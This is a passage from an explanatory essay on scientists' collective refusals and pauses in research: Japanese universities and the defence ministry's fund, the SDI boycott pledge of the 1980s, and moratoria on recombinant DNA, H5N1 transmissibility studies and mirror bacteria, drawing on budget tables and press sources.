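Universities, however, could stop their own staff from applying, because the fund's rules require applicants to have their institution's consent. This applied even to professors who disagreed with the Council and had never signed anything. In October 2017 the University of the Ryukyus adopted a policy against research aimed directly at military use and research paid for by bodies that oversee armed forces. Univ Journal described the policy as virtually prohibiting applications to the fund. Shinshu University also refused to let its staff apply,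 on the ground that the military might use their results. In 2018 Hokkaido University went further and gave up the rest of a grant it had won two years earlier for work on reducing the drag on ships.

In *日本学術会議の「2017年声明」を考える* (杉山 2017), Sugiyama, a historian of science, discusses whether the Council's statement, which is restricted to "universities and the like", should reach further. Companies and most other applicants were under no similar pressure to stay away.

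### What happened to the applications

The table shows the fund's budget and how many projects applicants proposed each year. "Universities" includes technical colleges and research institutes that several universities share. The figures up to 2025 come from 防衛装備庁's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), the procurement agency's guide for applicants. The 2026 figures come from a report by the news agency Kyodo, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) relayed in Chinese in *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026).

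| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Applications from universities | Applications from companies and public institutes | University projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 4 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 3 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 5 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 1 |
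| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 5 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 8 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 30 |

University applications fell most in 2016, from 58 to 23, before the Council's statement. Applications from companies and public institutes fell by the same proportion, so the fall was probably not a moral protest. Only 9 of the 109 applicants had succeeded in the first year, which may have discouraged everyone.

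Universities began to diverge from other applicants in 2017, when the ministry raised the budget to 18 times its previous level. Applications from companies and public institutes almost quadrupled that year, while those from universities fell by one. University applications then dropped to 9 a year by 2019. Universities submitted more than half of all applications in 2015 but fewer than one in twelve in 2020.

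This is better evidence than exists for most campaigns, because it compares applicants to the same fund in the same years, some under pressure to refuse and others not. The astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi, a critic of the fund, also thought the Council's objection might explain the decline (Japan Press, 2019). However, much of the new money in 2017 was for large projects costing up to 2 billion yen over five years, which may have suited companies better than professors. Public debate about military research had also begun before the statement, so the figures don't distinguish the Council's influence from that of the wider controversy.

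The refusals did little to stop the ministry from spending its money. None of the 14 projects it accepted in 2017 came from a university, as Univ Journal reported. The ministry then accepted between 20 and 25 projects a year until 2024. The figures may also overstate how completely universities stayed away, because they count only the lead researcher's institution. University staff can join a project that a company leads, and the procurement agency allows partner institutions to remain anonymous.

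### Why the universities came back

In July 2022 the Council effectively accepted research with both civilian and military uses. According to The Japan News' *Applications from Universities Triple for Defense Research Subsidy Program* (2025), the Council called it "unrealistic" to draw a sharp line between technologies that could and could not serve the military. University applications doubled in 2023, nearly doubled again in 2024, and then rose even faster. In 2026 universities again submitted just over half of all applications.

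The Council's change of position removed an obstacle, but money was probably at least as important. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the rise to financial pressure as well as shifting attitudes. *大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), an editorial in the Nagano regional newspaper 信濃毎日新聞, blames the fall in government grants to national universities since 2004 and compares the policy to starving out a besieged town. Shinshu University, also in Nagano, lifted its ban in November 2025 and won three awards in the next round. The editorial complains that the university's leaders rushed the decision and did not listen to staff and students who objected.

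The ministry also made its money easier to accept. Some universities had said they found it difficult to do research commissioned by the procurement agency. The Japan News reported that, in response, the agency introduced subsidies in 2025 for research that scientists initiate themselves, with a budget of 1 billion yen. In 2026 it added medicine as a topic, including emergency care and trauma treatment, and medical projects won 11 of the 47 awards, more than any other field. The agency tells applicants that it will not restrict publication, classify their results or judge proposals by their usefulness for military equipment.

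These changes are the clearest sign that the universities' reluctance affected the ministry's decisions. But the ministry changed its terms to end the refusals. Researchers who objected mainly to official supervision of their work got part of what they wanted, but those who objected to military research altogether got nothing.

Japanese newspapers disagree about whether the old rules protected academic freedom or violated it. *軍民両用技術の研究盛んに* (2026), a column in the conservative daily 世界日報, accuses the Council of creating an atmosphere in which universities could not take the ministry's money, and argues that researchers and universities should decide for themselves. *軍民両用研究/研究者を欺く軍事動員やめよ* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper しんぶん赤旗, calls the fund a military mobilisation that deceives researchers. The conservative complaint has some force, because a university ban did override scientists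 who saw nothing wrong with applying. But researchers whose laboratories depend on military funding may not feel free to refuse it either.

### The 2025 law on the Council

In June 2025 the Japanese parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The Council's relations with the government had been bad for years. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of its nominees, several of whom had criticised government policy, and he never gave specific reasons.

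Under the new law the Council chooses its own members, whom the prime minister used to appoint. But the prime minister appoints the auditors who inspect the Council's affairs, and a government committee evaluates its work. The state used to be responsible for the Council's costs but may now decide how large a subsidy to give. Supporters argued that a separate corporation would be more independent. Critics fear that a Council that has to satisfy government evaluators and ask for its budget will be less willing to issue another statement like the one in 2017.

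The Nagano newspaper says that the reorganisation weakened the basis for resisting military research and that applications spread as a result. The dates only partly support this. Applications had been rising since 2023, and the 2026 round closed in May, more than four months before the new corporation began work, although universities could see which way the government was moving. The law may change the chance that the Council will object again, but it does not cancel the earlier declarations or require any university to apply.

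Japan's government plans to set up permanent centres for defence-related basic research at universities and national institutes by fiscal 2031, according to a Nikkei report summarised in November 2026 by 오 in *日, 대학·국립연구기관에 방위전문연구소 신설...AI·우주 기초연구 강화*. The defence ministry says it has no national research corporation of its own for long-term work. A university that hosted such a centre would have buildings and posts that depended on defence money, so refusing the work later would be much harder than declining to apply for a grant.

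### German civil clauses

German universities have also written refusals into their rules. A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) commits a university to research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986, and dozens of other universities followed. Most of these clauses are broad statements of principle, so people can disagree about whether they rule out research with both civilian and military uses.

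A state government can remove these rules if it has the votes. North Rhine-Westphalia put a civil clause into its university law in 2014, and a new government removed it in 2019. Bavaria went further in 2024 and banned its universities from adopting such clauses. Under its law, the German armed forces and NATO allies may use research results, and universities are expected to cooperate with the armed forces when national security requires it. Opponents challenged the law in the state's constitutional court in 2025, partly because they say it violates academic freedom.

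The Bavarian ban prevents universities from refusing military funding on behalf of their staff, but it does not force individual professors to apply for it. Refusal is therefore a matter of personal conscience again, as it was for the eighteen physicists of Göttingen.

### Why one director was easier to replace than the universities

Bidault could end Joliot-Curie's influence over French nuclear research by dismissing him, because that influence came from a government appointment. His successor did not have to share his views, and Joliot-Curie's refusal did not oblige anyone else at the commission to refuse. The Japanese defence ministry, by contrast, could not dismiss the president of the University of the Ryukyus, and its own rules required each university's consent before a professor there could take the money.

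University rules also bound people who would never have signed a pledge, much as the North Carolina medical board's policy on executions did. At Shinshu, a willing professor could not apply until the university changed its rules. The American campus boycott of Star Wars research, by contrast, depended on professors choosing to sign.

A rule of this kind lasts only while the institution is willing to forgo the money. In 2016, when the whole fund was worth 600 million yen, a university gave up very little by refusing. Refusing became harder as the fund grew and other income shrank, and the ministry could wait because companies and public institutes were using the money. The French government took about a year to replace Joliot-Curie, while the Japanese ministry needed around a decade, and had to offer better terms, to bring the universities back to their 2015 share of applications.

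## Did the boycott of Star Wars research slow the programme?

The boycott probably did little to slow the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Congress slowed it by granting only about three-quarters of the money that Presidents Reagan and Bush requested for fiscal years 1985 to 1993, but the cuts began before anyone signed the pledge. Universities held only about 2 per cent of the programme's contract money in 1985, so most of the work could have continued even if every professor had refused to take part.

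### The recruiting drive and the pledge

In March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to find a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), covered sensors, interceptors, lasers, particle beams and the computers to control them. To protect the whole population, the finished system would have had to stop thousands of Soviet warheads almost without error.

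The Pentagon set up an office for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1984, with a branch for basic research under the physicist James Ionson. One official reason for the branch was to bring academics into SDI research, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors. The branch began recruiting on campuses in the spring of 1985 and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Its briefing document for researchers presented the inquiries as an overwhelming welcome from the academic community.

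Many academics did not want the Pentagon to count them as supporters. That June, MIT's president, Paul Gray, told graduating students that the Pentagon was using contracts to create an "implicit institutional endorsement" (Bridger, 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*). Caltech's president complained that an announcement had made his institute sound like a major SDI site, when it had one electrical engineer with a six-month contract. Ionson always denied the political motive. When a reporter asked him in 1988 whether his branch was partly a way to win support on campus, he called the idea "garbage, absolute garbage" (Charles, *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*).

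Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote the pledge of non-participation in response to the recruiting, and began circulating it in May 1985. Thomsen (2018) reprints the whole text in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. The signatories argued that a reliable shield for the population was not feasible and that a partial one would drive both sides to build more weapons. They expected SDI funding to bring secrecy onto campuses, since officials conceded that any successful unclassified project might become classified. Like the Cornell physicist David Mermin, they thought taking the money would lend the programme political support, and they hoped refusing it would help turn the public and Congress against SDI.

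### Who signed

By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them most of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (The Press, 1985) reported that 42 of Princeton's 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed, along with 25 of its 42 mathematicians. At Harvard, only a third of the physicists had signed.

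On 13 May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, a total of 6,500. Another count from 1986, which uses broader categories and is probably a little later, gives 3,850 faculty and senior researchers and 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers, a total of 6,700. *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, by John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois and one of the campaign's leaders, rounds the total up to nearly 7,000.

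The organisers were proudest of their support in the best physics departments, reporting signatures from 54 per cent of the faculty in the top 14 in late 1985 and 57 per cent in the top 20 by May 1986. Kogut later put the second figure at nearly 60 per cent and counted 21 Nobel laureates among the signatories. Many signatories did not oppose military research in general. According to a press release from the peace group SANE, cited by Bridger, many ordinarily accepted other military funding.

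Petitions attract people who agree with them, so a random survey is a better guide to what physicists thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, paid a polling firm to telephone 549 members of the American Physical Society. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 54 per cent called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed, but they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 per cent to 21. Most physicists thus disliked the missile shield but supported research on it, which the pledge asked them to refuse.

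### Did SDI need the people who refused?

Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge "will not have any impact on the program whatsoever", because the vast majority of signatories worked in irrelevant fields. Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, likewise told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic research and that he thought few engineers had signed. A spokesman added that Ionson's branch had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them.

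Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, insisted that the pledge would have an effect but conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

The SDI office had an interest in making its funding look popular, and some of the 3,000 proposals may have come from small companies, which the branch also funded. But with ten proposals for every award, the office could lose many applicants and still spend its budget. The refusals might have kept away some of the best physicists and so lowered the quality of the research, but a count of proposals cannot measure that effect.

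The contract figures support Ionson. The GAO looked at $959 million of fiscal 1985 contracts for which the office had recorded the type of contractor:

| Contractor | Amount (million dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses | 799.7 | 83.4% |
| Other non-profit organisations | 78.0 | 8.1% |
| Department of Energy laboratories | 62.9 | 6.6% |
| Universities | 18.6 | 1.9% |

The auditors warned that these records were incomplete. The records also covered only main contractors, so they missed any university that worked under a company's contract. But the universities' true share would have to be many times larger than recorded for a campus boycott to threaten the whole programme.

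The boycott did not visibly hold back the basic research branch either. Its budget rose from $28 million in fiscal 1985 to a planned $111 million in fiscal 1986, when most of the signatories signed. Some of the increase was for small businesses and medical uses of lasers, but funding for the core research programme still roughly tripled, from $24 million to $76 million. In 1988 SDI was funding work at Cornell itself, where the electrical engineer J.R. Shealy used the money to grow semiconductor crystals.

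It is uncertain how many signatories kept their promise, because the published counts cover only signatures, not later applications. Ionson was probably right that many had little to give up. But some expected to lose by signing. The Princeton physicist and mathematician Elliott Lieb thought refusal would probably hurt individual researchers, and a colleague, Peter Meyers, told reporters that military research was "where the money is these days".

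### Why laboratory employees signed a different letter

A boycott by the staff of companies and government laboratories would have been far more serious for SDI, since these employers had about 90 per cent of the recorded contract money. In March 1986 fourteen well-known scientists began collecting signatures from current and former staff of such laboratories, but they did not ask anyone to refuse work.

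The result was a moderate appeal to Congress, in an open letter dated 19 June. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) wrote that making nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future. They complained that the administration had given a false impression of nearly unanimous support among scientists, and asked Congress to limit SDI "to a scale appropriate to exploratory research". Pierre Hohenberg, a sponsor who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, said the aim was to keep SDI what the administration called it, a research programme.

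Physics Today explained that the laboratory scientists had not copied the professors' pledge because they usually had little control over where their funding came from. For some of them, a promise to refuse SDI money would have been close to a promise to resign. The physicist Philip Anderson signed the pledge as a professor at Princeton but sponsored the milder letter as a retired member of Bell Laboratories. The letter listed six of its fourteen sponsors, including Anderson, as retired or under a former post, so the laboratories they named could no longer dismiss them.

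Richard Ruquist, who had worked on missile defence since 1966, resigned from a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme in public. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job* that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career, and that he might be the first person to leave the defence establishment for this purpose.

Laboratory employees may also have been less opposed to SDI than professors were. Bridger describes research by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who found that many staff at the Livermore weapons laboratory sincerely believed their nuclear weapons prevented war. But they did not necessarily support SDI, because Reagan wanted to replace the deterrence they believed in. A 1987 Livermore study criticised SDI technology as deeply vulnerable. The absence of a pledge at the laboratories is therefore weak evidence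 that their staff supported the programme.

### The academic-freedom objection

Some academics who opposed SDI also opposed the boycott. Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency in the early 1960s, had deep concerns about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he warned against pressing colleagues over what research they did and whose money they accepted. He argued that academics depend on one another's professional judgement, and that peer review should assess the quality of work, not whether it serves a just cause. He thought even informal pressure damaged a university's intellectual life.

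The boycott was voluntary, so Shealy could still take SDI money at Cornell. But the signatories also promised to encourage others to refuse. A young physicist who wanted SDI money in a department like Princeton's would have known that most of the people judging her for tenure were against it. Ruina's worry seems reasonable in such a department, even if nobody intended to pressure her.

The signatories could answer that SDI also threatened academic freedom, through secrecy and through officials like Donald Hicks, who did not want the Pentagon to fund its critics. A researcher who depended on military grants might feel more pressure from Hicks than from her colleagues.

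Kogut defended the boycott mainly by arguing that SDI would make nuclear war more likely, which he called the "overriding reason" for refusing. He thought weapons in space would threaten the other side with a first strike and give it a reason to strike first. If he was right, the boycott was worth some discomfort in physics departments. But Ruina was objecting to a method of persuasion that he thought harmful whatever the cause, and supporters of SDI could have used the same method against physicists who worked on arms control.

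### What Congress did with the budget

The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* gives the president's request and the final appropriation for each year. The last column is calculated from these rounded figures.

| Fiscal year | Requested (billion dollars) | Appropriated (billion dollars) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
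| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 70% |

These figures cover only the Defense Department's part of the programme. Newspapers often quoted higher requests, such as $5.3 billion for 1987, which probably included the Department of Energy's part.

SDI still grew quickly at first. Robert Hale of the Congressional Budget Office told a House hearing that its funding had risen by 85 per cent after inflation in 1986 and by 17 per cent in 1987, and that it was by then by far the largest research programme in the Defense Department (*Statement of Robert F. Hale*, 1987). But it grew far less than its managers had planned. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported that in 1985 the administration was proposing to spend $26 billion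 over five years. Congress appropriated less than $15 billion for 1985 to 1989.

The cuts did delay the work. After the first cut, the SDI office postponed some new projects and stretched out several existing ones, according to its report in the collection of the Reagan Library (2025). In March 1988 Reagan complained that Congress had "set the program back one to two years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Demands That Congress Keep ‘Star Wars’ Alive*.

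The pledge probably did not start the cuts to SDI's budget, because Congress made the first one in 1984, before the pledge existed. In April 1985 critics in Congress were attacking the next budget because SDI could not spend the money it had. The Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* reported that the programme had used only 2.5 per cent of its 1985 money in the first five months. The newspaper's *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in 'Star War' Funds Request* reported that in early May, when the pledge was only beginning to circulate, a House subcommittee accepted a recommendation to allow $2.5 billion of the $3.7 billion requested for 1986. The full House later authorised the same amount.

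A better argument that the pledge slowed the programme is that Congress cut its budget requests more deeply after thousands of scientists had signed. Congress granted 76 per cent of the request for 1986 but only about two-thirds of the requests for the next two years. However, the 1987 request was 30 per cent larger than the one before, and Congress had just passed a law to force down the federal deficit.

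In June 1986 the Senate Armed Services Committee cut the 1987 request for SDI. Its members cited the state of the budget and growing scepticism about whether the programme could work, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). In August the House voted 239 to 176 for a still lower figure, and the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Cut ‘Star Wars’ Funds* (1986) linked that vote to the deficit and arms control.

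### Did the signatories change any minds?

The signatories may have added to the scepticism in Congress, but so did physicists who had not signed the pledge. Legislators could learn about SDI's technical limits from people who had no objection to taking SDI money. In 1984 Ashton Carter of MIT wrote a background paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that called the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to guide national policy. Former government advisers such as Richard Garwin and Sidney Drell testified that SDI technology would be ineffective and wasteful. In 1987 the American Physical Society published a very critical study of laser and particle-beam weapons. Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* argued that expert studies had given sobering evidence of SDI's limits and that many members of Congress knew its technical credibility was declining.

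Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. Historians have been more cautious. Bridger credits scientists' unity and technical arguments with turning Congress against an earlier missile defence system around 1970. On SDI, she emphasises that an unprecedented number of scientists and engineers spoke out, and that thousands refused contracts while thousands of others accepted them, but she does not attribute the budget cuts to the boycott. Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* treats the boycott as a social movement that challenged how universities and the military did research together. The movement could have changed how physicists saw their own responsibilities without hindering SDI.

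The campaign had little visible effect on public opinion in its first months. CBS News and the *New York Times* asked Americans in January 1985 whether a Star Wars system could work, and 62 per cent said yes. In November, after the pledge had spread to dozens of campuses, 58 per cent said yes. The drop is small enough to be due to chance. If it was real, the Union of Concerned Scientists' television advertisements could also have contributed.

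The signatories had more success in denying SDI the appearance of academic support. In 1985 Ionson's branch boasted about its welcome on campuses. A year later several SDI officials stayed away from sessions at an American Physical Society meeting in Washington, and Worden said the evening session "looked like an occasion to beat up on SDI". The programme's defenders formed their own committee, which included John Wheeler, who had recruited physicists for the hydrogen bomb. The committee had around 90 scientists when the pledge had 6,500 signatures.

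That embarrassment did not produce a lasting majority against missile defence in Congress. In June 1988 House and Senate negotiators halted five years of rapid funding growth by limiting the next increase to 3 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The Clinton administration dropped the SDI name in 1993 and asked for less money. But after Republicans won control of Congress, lawmakers appropriated $3.4 billion for missile defence for 1996, compared with the president's request of $2.9 billion.

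## When have scientists halted a line of research by agreement?

Scientists have halted a line of research by agreement at least three times, each time in biology. In 1974 they put off some experiments with recombinant DNA for about seven months. In 2012 they began a year-long pause in experiments to make bird flu more contagious, and since 2024 the researchers who hoped to build "mirror" bacteria have given up that aim. Most of the people who made these promises ran the laboratories that could have done the work, and the US government later made restraint a condition of its funding. Similar calls from 2015 onwards against making heritable edits to human genes did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

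### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was among the first to make it, using a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. A colleague warned him that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories, and Berg put the work aside.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined DNA in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass on, and got bacteria to copy it. Other scientists soon wrote to ask for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them were planning the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Participants at a conference raised the danger with the National Academy of Sciences, which then asked Berg to lead a committee.

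The committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The letter asked scientists everywhere to join the committee in deferring two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to produce toxins. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. For other animal DNA, the letter asked only for caution. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

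The eleven signatories thus pledged not to do the experiments themselves and asked other scientists not to do them either. Cohen and Boyer both signed, so the pledge covered the laboratories best placed to do the experiments.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". No breach has come to light since, although nobody inspected laboratories. The pause probably changed what researchers did, because some had already requested materials for the very experiments the committee wanted them to defer.

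In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says that the scientists did not start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. Most participants agreed that research should resume under strict precautions, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

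The NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The highest level required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

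NIH funded most American recombinant DNA research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, whether or not a researcher had agreed with Berg. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his grants. NIH had already begun to relax the guidelines by then, because experience suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than Berg's committee had feared.

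### How companies treated the guidelines

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Boyer had co-founded one of them, Genentech, in April 1976, less than two years after he signed the letter. Companies generally said they would comply voluntarily, and in 1980 NIH set up a procedure for reviewing their plans. The companies objected mainly to revealing trade secrets and to a ten-litre limit on each culture, which is far too little for manufacturing a drug. The drug company Eli Lilly asked NIH for permission to exceed the limit to produce insulin, and NIH granted the request.

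Genentech could also follow the guidelines easily because it built its gene for human insulin chemically, and the guidelines treated synthetic DNA much more leniently than DNA copied from human cells. A Harvard group under Walter Gilbert, which was trying to use the gene copied from human cells, had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down that had the necessary containment. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech announced its success in September 1978.

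In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, committed one of the best-known breaches of the guidelines. While racing to copy the rat insulin gene, they used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only when a journalist at *Science* reported it.

The companies' good behaviour is weak evidence that they respected the scientists' pledge. Congress was considering several bills that would have turned the guidelines into law for everyone, and an accident at a company would have made such a law more likely. Local governments could also act, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did when it suspended the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 and then passed an ordinance that covered companies as well as universities.

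### A year's pause on bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. In 2011 two research groups altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both.

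That December the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish the groups' main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on any work that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets.

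The H5N1 researchers were already under government pressure when they announced their pause, so it is unclear how voluntary it was. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* noted that Paul Keim, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka. The researchers' employers do not seem to have resisted it. Wisconsin put the announcement on its news site, under the headline *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

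The researchers extended the 60-day pause to allow time for safety reviews, and it lasted just over a year. By October some of them wanted to resume. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that scientists should do so wherever their governments and institutions had approved the conditions. Governments disagreed about the conditions. The paper reported that Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level appropriate, while Canada's public health agency required the highest.

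The researchers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, in the letter *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They argued that the benefits of the research outweighed its risks, because a virus that spread between mammals might also emerge in nature. But they told scientists in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, to wait until the US government had settled its rules, which it published the following month.

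The researchers appear to have kept this pledge, and it delayed a specific kind of experiment for a year. Both groups had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and their papers came out in full during the pause, after the advisory board changed its mind.

The US government later went much further than the researchers had. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous, and it lifted this restriction only in December 2017. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. Wain-Hobson, a critic of such work, interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). The 2012 signatories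 deserve little credit for the ban, since they had wanted to continue their research.

### The scientists who gave up mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

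In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to choose bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", one participant, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. That year the NSF granted $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota shared the grant. Funders in China and Europe supported related work.

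Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who studies the risks of biotechnology, began to worry that such a bacterium might be impossible to stop. In 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might not detect reversed ones. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack such a bacterium either. A larger group, including Adamala, then tried to disprove the danger but became convinced it was real.

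In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to create them. Several of the scientists were giving up an ambition of their own. Glass told Ornes that he had started "feeling ill" when he realised where two decades of his work might lead. In Think Global Health, scientists involved in the response wrote that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise found no group known to be working on it in July 2026.

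The scientists gave up a distant goal and can still pursue most of the research in their field. They can make mirror proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and build ordinary cells from non-living parts. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Such work could make a mirror cell easier to build later, although it is not itself mirror biology.

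Several funders and institutions have since adopted the scientists' position. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar refusal in November 2025. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the Venter Institute, where Glass works, recommends preventing the creation of such bacteria. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. The British government's research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

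The strongest rule is in the United States, where a July 2026 policy bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and includes the "creation of mirror organisms" in a footnote (United States Government, 2026). Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy, which President Trump ordered in 2025, was mainly aimed at research on natural pathogens. But the scientists' warning probably prompted the footnote, since few people in government had heard of mirror life before the scientists began briefing them in 2024.

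It is unclear how long the scientists will hold back. Some doubt the danger. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. The main dispute is over mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the structures that assemble proteins in a cell. Adamala wants research to stop before anyone makes one, because she thinks making a mirror cell from there would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop them because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemical methods do.

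The scientists' decision to renounce mirror bacteria has already inspired a proposal that AI researchers make a similar commitment. But nobody can build a mirror bacterium today, so the scientists have not yet faced the hardest test, which is keeping their commitment while a competitor goes ahead.

### The call that He Jiankui ignored

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such changes much easier, and that March two groups of scientists called for restraint. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues asked researchers not to edit human embryos, even in the laboratory. In *Science*, eighteen authors, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, wanted to allow laboratory research but strongly discouraged anyone from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. That December the organisers of an international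 summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start such a pregnancy until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society.

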